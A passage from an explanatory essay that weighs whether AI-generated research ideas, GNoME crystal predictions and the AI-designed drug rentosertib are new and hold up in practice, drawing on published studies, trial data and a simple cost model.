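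Transfer to new problems may be the hardest sign to produce without understanding. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, relying on three published theorems that it had not formalised. This shows that people can reuse the proof's method, with or without AI's help. To learn whether Claude understands the method, testers would have to give it problems that need the same idea but don't resemble the original, with no hint that the idea applies. They could compare its results with those of an equally capable model that had never seen the proof. Tao describes the model behind the proof as internal to Anthropic, so outside researchers may have to leave that experiment to the company for now.

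## Do outputs judged new hold up in use?

Lean can check even a very long formal proof within a day, but no program can do the same for a research idea, a crystal or a medicine. People find out whether these are any good by using them, which can take months or years. Until then, they may have only an expert's opinion that the output is new.

It is easy to confuse the share of outputs that experts judge new, the share that work, and the share that are better than what people already had. An entirely new drug can do nothing, or it can work but be no better than an older one.

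### Research ideas before and after the experiment

The best-known evidence that AI ideas are new comes from Si, Yang and Hashimoto's *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They asked 49 language-processing researchers for one idea each about new ways to prompt language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model put every proposal into the same style to hide its origin, and 79 experts rated the proposals from 1 to 10. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but that difference could be due to chance.

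The two sides didn't submit comparable ideas, though. The system wrote 4,000 candidates per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and submitted the ones it ranked highest. Most of the researchers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas, so it was close to their typical work. The experts also agreed with one another only a little more often than chance. Gupta and Pruthi later searched for sources and found that some proposals from the same system repeated published methods.

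In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had people carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones without revealing which were which. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote four-page papers, and 58 experts reviewed the papers and code blind.

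| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas fell significantly further than the human ideas on all four scores. They also finished lower, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The study shows that the AI ideas lost their early lead, but not whether the human ideas were better.

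Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. Afterwards they saw that "Empathetic Cascading Networks", for example, did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy use of computing power, which hardly anyone had mentioned when reading the proposals. In six AI projects, the researchers had planned to use human judges but switched to automatic evaluation to save money. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions.

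Part of the fall may be due to lucky first ratings. The 24 AI ideas started with an average of 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with 5.48 and 5.57 for the two full sets of AI ideas in the 2024 study. The 19 human ideas started slightly below their full set, at 4.83 against 5.10. Ratings this noisy tend to move back towards the average when someone rates the same ideas again. If both groups had started at their full-set averages, the swing in effectiveness would have been a little over 1 point instead of 1.8. Luck doesn't explain the fall in novelty, because the 24 AI ideas started with fairly typical novelty scores.

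Neither study reports what share of the ideas worked. A later one by some of the same researchers comes closer.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 experiment, in which people carried out the ideas, with the models of late 2026. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, had software carry out the ideas instead. One of their two problems was to improve a method for training a small model in mathematics, and the existing method reached 48.0% accuracy. Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed 50 ideas and wrote the code for them itself, and 84% ran and produced a result.

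Most of the ideas that ran were probably not improvements. In a longer search with three models, the ideas that changed the training method rather than its settings averaged between 44.5% and 46.5%, below the score of the method they were meant to improve. The best of these ideas reached 67.4%. An approach with carefully tuned settings reached 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford class with the same assignment.

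The other problem was to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The search cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1. An idea can therefore improve on the researchers' chosen starting point and still be far behind what people had already achieved. Si and colleagues didn't measure novelty, but they noticed that several of the ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months.

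Those models are no longer the leading ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested newer models on eight AI research problems. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while another model wrote all the code. The study compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem, drawn from 24 experts in all. To reach the same score, the experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, and the experts' cost $9,123.

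A model also sorted 540 of the AI submissions by novelty and found none with a major component that was missing from the literature. Most of the stronger ones combined known methods. The experts' own submissions contained no such invention either. Of these, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% modified one. On these problems, a high share of submissions could therefore improve on what existed without any of them being a real invention.

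But the problems came with a clear score to improve, which most research lacks. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0, and its factor relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That drop could be chance, since there were only four problems, and the experts always had the score.

Choosing what to work on is a separate skill, which *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals using literature up to the end of 2025, and Zhong and colleagues compared these with papers people published in 2026. The models often chose the same problems as the human researchers but rarely the same approaches. In blind reviews, the AI proposals fell furthest behind the human papers on expected chance of success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so the most unusual ones don't seem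 to have been opportunities people had overlooked.

That comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. The papers came from projects that somebody had thought worth finishing, while many human proposals never get that far. Several of the models were also small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. And the reviewers were again predicting success, which the 2025 experiment showed to be difficult. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) reports that expert reviewers gave about equal ratings to one-page AI and human plans for the same eight physics projects, though nobody carried out those plans.

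Using AI judges makes the first rate even less trustworthy. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI hypotheses based on puzzles from their own papers, and collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings. AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. They also rated the AI hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own, by 6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nothing in the scientists' ratings supported this preference. The scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended more than twice as much on how likely they thought it was to be true as on its novelty.

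In *AgentIdeaBench* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), three AI judges scored ideas from 33 models. Letting models search the literature themselves made their ideas more feasible and specific but no more original. The judges had to compare each idea with earlier papers, which probably makes their novelty scores more reliable than an unaided opinion.

### Crystals that exist on a list

In November 2023, researchers at Google announced that their system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which almost 400,000 were stable. They described the result as "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". A structure counts as stable if it could not lower its energy by breaking up into other compounds. GNoME makes many of its candidates by swapping elements in known crystals, so it is not a generative model in the strict sense. A neural network then estimates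 each candidate's energy, and slower physical calculations check the promising ones.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) proposed three tests for the compounds on such a list. A laboratory should be able to make the compound, it should be more than a trivial variation on a known one, and it should show some sign of being useful. They picked ten entries at random from the 384,870 stable structures and found that each had essentially the same structure as a known crystal.

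Another of their examples shows how an old structure can look new. GNoME predicted a compound of terbium, samarium, selenium and oxygen in which terbium and samarium atoms occupy separate, regular positions. The two metals are so alike that in a real crystal they would almost certainly share positions at random. Without the artificial order, the structure is that of a known compound of lanthanum, selenium and oxygen. The calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero and so leave out the tendency of similar atoms to mix.

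This error appears to be common. The four most frequent symmetry types on the list, which make up about a third of its entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among the 24 most frequent types in known crystals, only one lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for about 1% of those crystals. About another 11% of the list's entries contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, and few of these could become practical materials.

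Ten entries are a small sample. If a quarter of the list had truly new structures, ten entries chosen at random would still include none of them about 6% of the time. Cheetham and Seshadri expected the list to contain some strikingly new compounds, and thought many of the proposed compositions credible. A known structure with different elements is also a new compound in the ordinary sense, and chemists have made important discoveries by exploring such variations. But such a compound is new in a much weaker sense than the announcement suggested.

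Far less is known about how many of the structures can be made. Google's researchers reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of them, about 0.2% of the stable list. The share that could be made is probably much higher, since nobody has tried to make most of them. Those 736 are evidence that the predictions can be right, but the laboratories made them without GNoME.

In 2023, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported making dozens of new compounds from a separate list of predictions that drew partly on Google's data. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined its results the next year and concluded that it had made no new materials. The robot did make real compounds, but about two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known ones in which different elements share positions in the crystal. Cheetham and Seshadri found the same problem in the GNoME list.

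On the third rate, Cheetham and Seshadri pointed out that nobody had demonstrated a use for any of the 384,870 entries, so they called them "proposed compounds" and reserved the word "material" for something with a function. Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that AI still needs deep chemical insight to turn predictions into real materials, because data are scarce and making materials is complex.

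### The long way to a medicine

Rentosertib is a better case for AI, because both the drug and the idea behind it have passed several real tests. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. One AI system picked out TNIK, a protein involved in scarring, as a promising target, and another designed a molecule to block it. Existing drugs for the disease act on other targets, so both the molecule and the approach were new.

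| Stage | What it tests | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animals | Does the molecule block its target and reduce scarring? | Candidate chosen after 18 months |
| Phase 1 | Do people tolerate it? | Passed, 30 months after the project began |
| Phase 2a | Do patients tolerate it, and is there any sign of benefit? | 71 patients for 12 weeks |
| Phase 2b | Which dose works best in a larger group? | Skipped in China |
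| Phase 3 | Does it help many patients over a longer time? | 320 patients planned, for 52 weeks |
| Approval and use | Do benefits outweigh harms in ordinary practice? | Not reached |

AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the development times, and Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports the skipped stage. The first patient in the Phase 3 trial received a dose in September 2026.

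The Phase 2a result was encouraging. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), the amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 on a placebo. But only 18 patients took that dose and 17 took the placebo. One patient who gained an extra 500 millilitres would raise the average of an 18-person group by about 28. The company also highlights the best of three dosing schedules, and the best result among several small groups tends to be larger than the true effect. The trial lasted twelve weeks, which is too short to show what happens over a year.

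Rentosertib is new, and there is some evidence that it works, but we don't yet know whether it is better than existing drugs. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, quotes Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, on what it would mean "if we outperform the standard of care". The Phase 3 trial compares the drug with a placebo, so even a clear success may not show whether it outperforms existing drugs.

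One promising drug doesn't show how often the method succeeds. Insilico Medicine reports 31 drug candidates, of which 13 have permission for trials in people and one has reached Phase 3. These figures don't give a success rate, because many of the others are still in development.

### Comparing like with like

In medicine, most human ideas fail too. According to the trade association BIO, drug programmes that entered Phase 1 trials between 2011 and 2020 had only about an 8% chance of reaching approval. It would be unreasonable to dismiss AI because most of its molecules fail.

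A fair comparison is between candidates at the same stage. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted AI-discovered drugs that had finished a trial phase. Of these, 21 of 24 had passed Phase 1 and 4 of 10 had passed Phase 2, compared with usual rates of about 52% and 29%. The Phase 1 figure is promising, but that phase mainly tests safety. Phase 2 is where many drugs turn out not to work, and ten cases are far too few to show whether AI-discovered drugs do better there, since their true pass rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

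For research ideas, the 2025 experiment comes closest to such a comparison, because it tested human and model ideas in the same way. The human ideas also did poorly, but their earlier ratings had been less misleading than those of the model ideas.

### When is a low success rate good enough?

A low success rate matters little if failures are cheap to find. Suppose each idea costs $g$ to produce and $c$ to check, and a share $p$ of ideas work. If the check makes no mistakes, the average cost of finding one that works is

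$$\frac{g+c}{p}.$$

The 2025 experiment gives a realistic price for an expensive check. It paid researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and reviewers $50 per review. For an average project, that comes to about $2,870 before computing costs. The 2024 study paid $300 for a human idea. Suppose that an AI idea costs $1, and that 1% of AI ideas and 4% of human ideas work. (The last three figures are invented.)

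| Cost of finding one idea that works | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| If a check costs $10 | $1,100 | $7,750 |
| If a check costs $2,870 | $287,100 | $79,250 |

If a working idea is worth $100,000, paying for the AI ideas is very profitable with the cheap check but loses a lot of money with the expensive one. The human ideas are worth paying for in both cases. With these figures, AI is the cheaper source of working ideas only when a check costs less than about $99. The same 1% success rate can therefore be acceptable for a change to a computer program that an automatic test can judge in minutes, but far too low for a project that takes a researcher three months.

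The example assumes an endless supply of different ideas. If only 200 of 4,000 ideas are distinct, a 1% success rate yields two working ideas on average, however long the system runs. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) explains that the quality of the best idea also depends on how much the ideas vary, along with their number and average quality. Si and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a model on the results of its own experiments in the mathematics and language-model problems. The model's average idea improved, but its best did not. By the end of training on the language-model problem, 119 of the 128 ideas in a batch were versions of the same two simple changes.

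Developers can also run cheap checks before expensive ones. Insilico Medicine reports making and testing 60 to 200 molecules per programme to choose one candidate, so nearly all the failures happen in the laboratory. A failed trial is expensive, and patients with a fatal disease may also spend a year taking a drug that does nothing for them.
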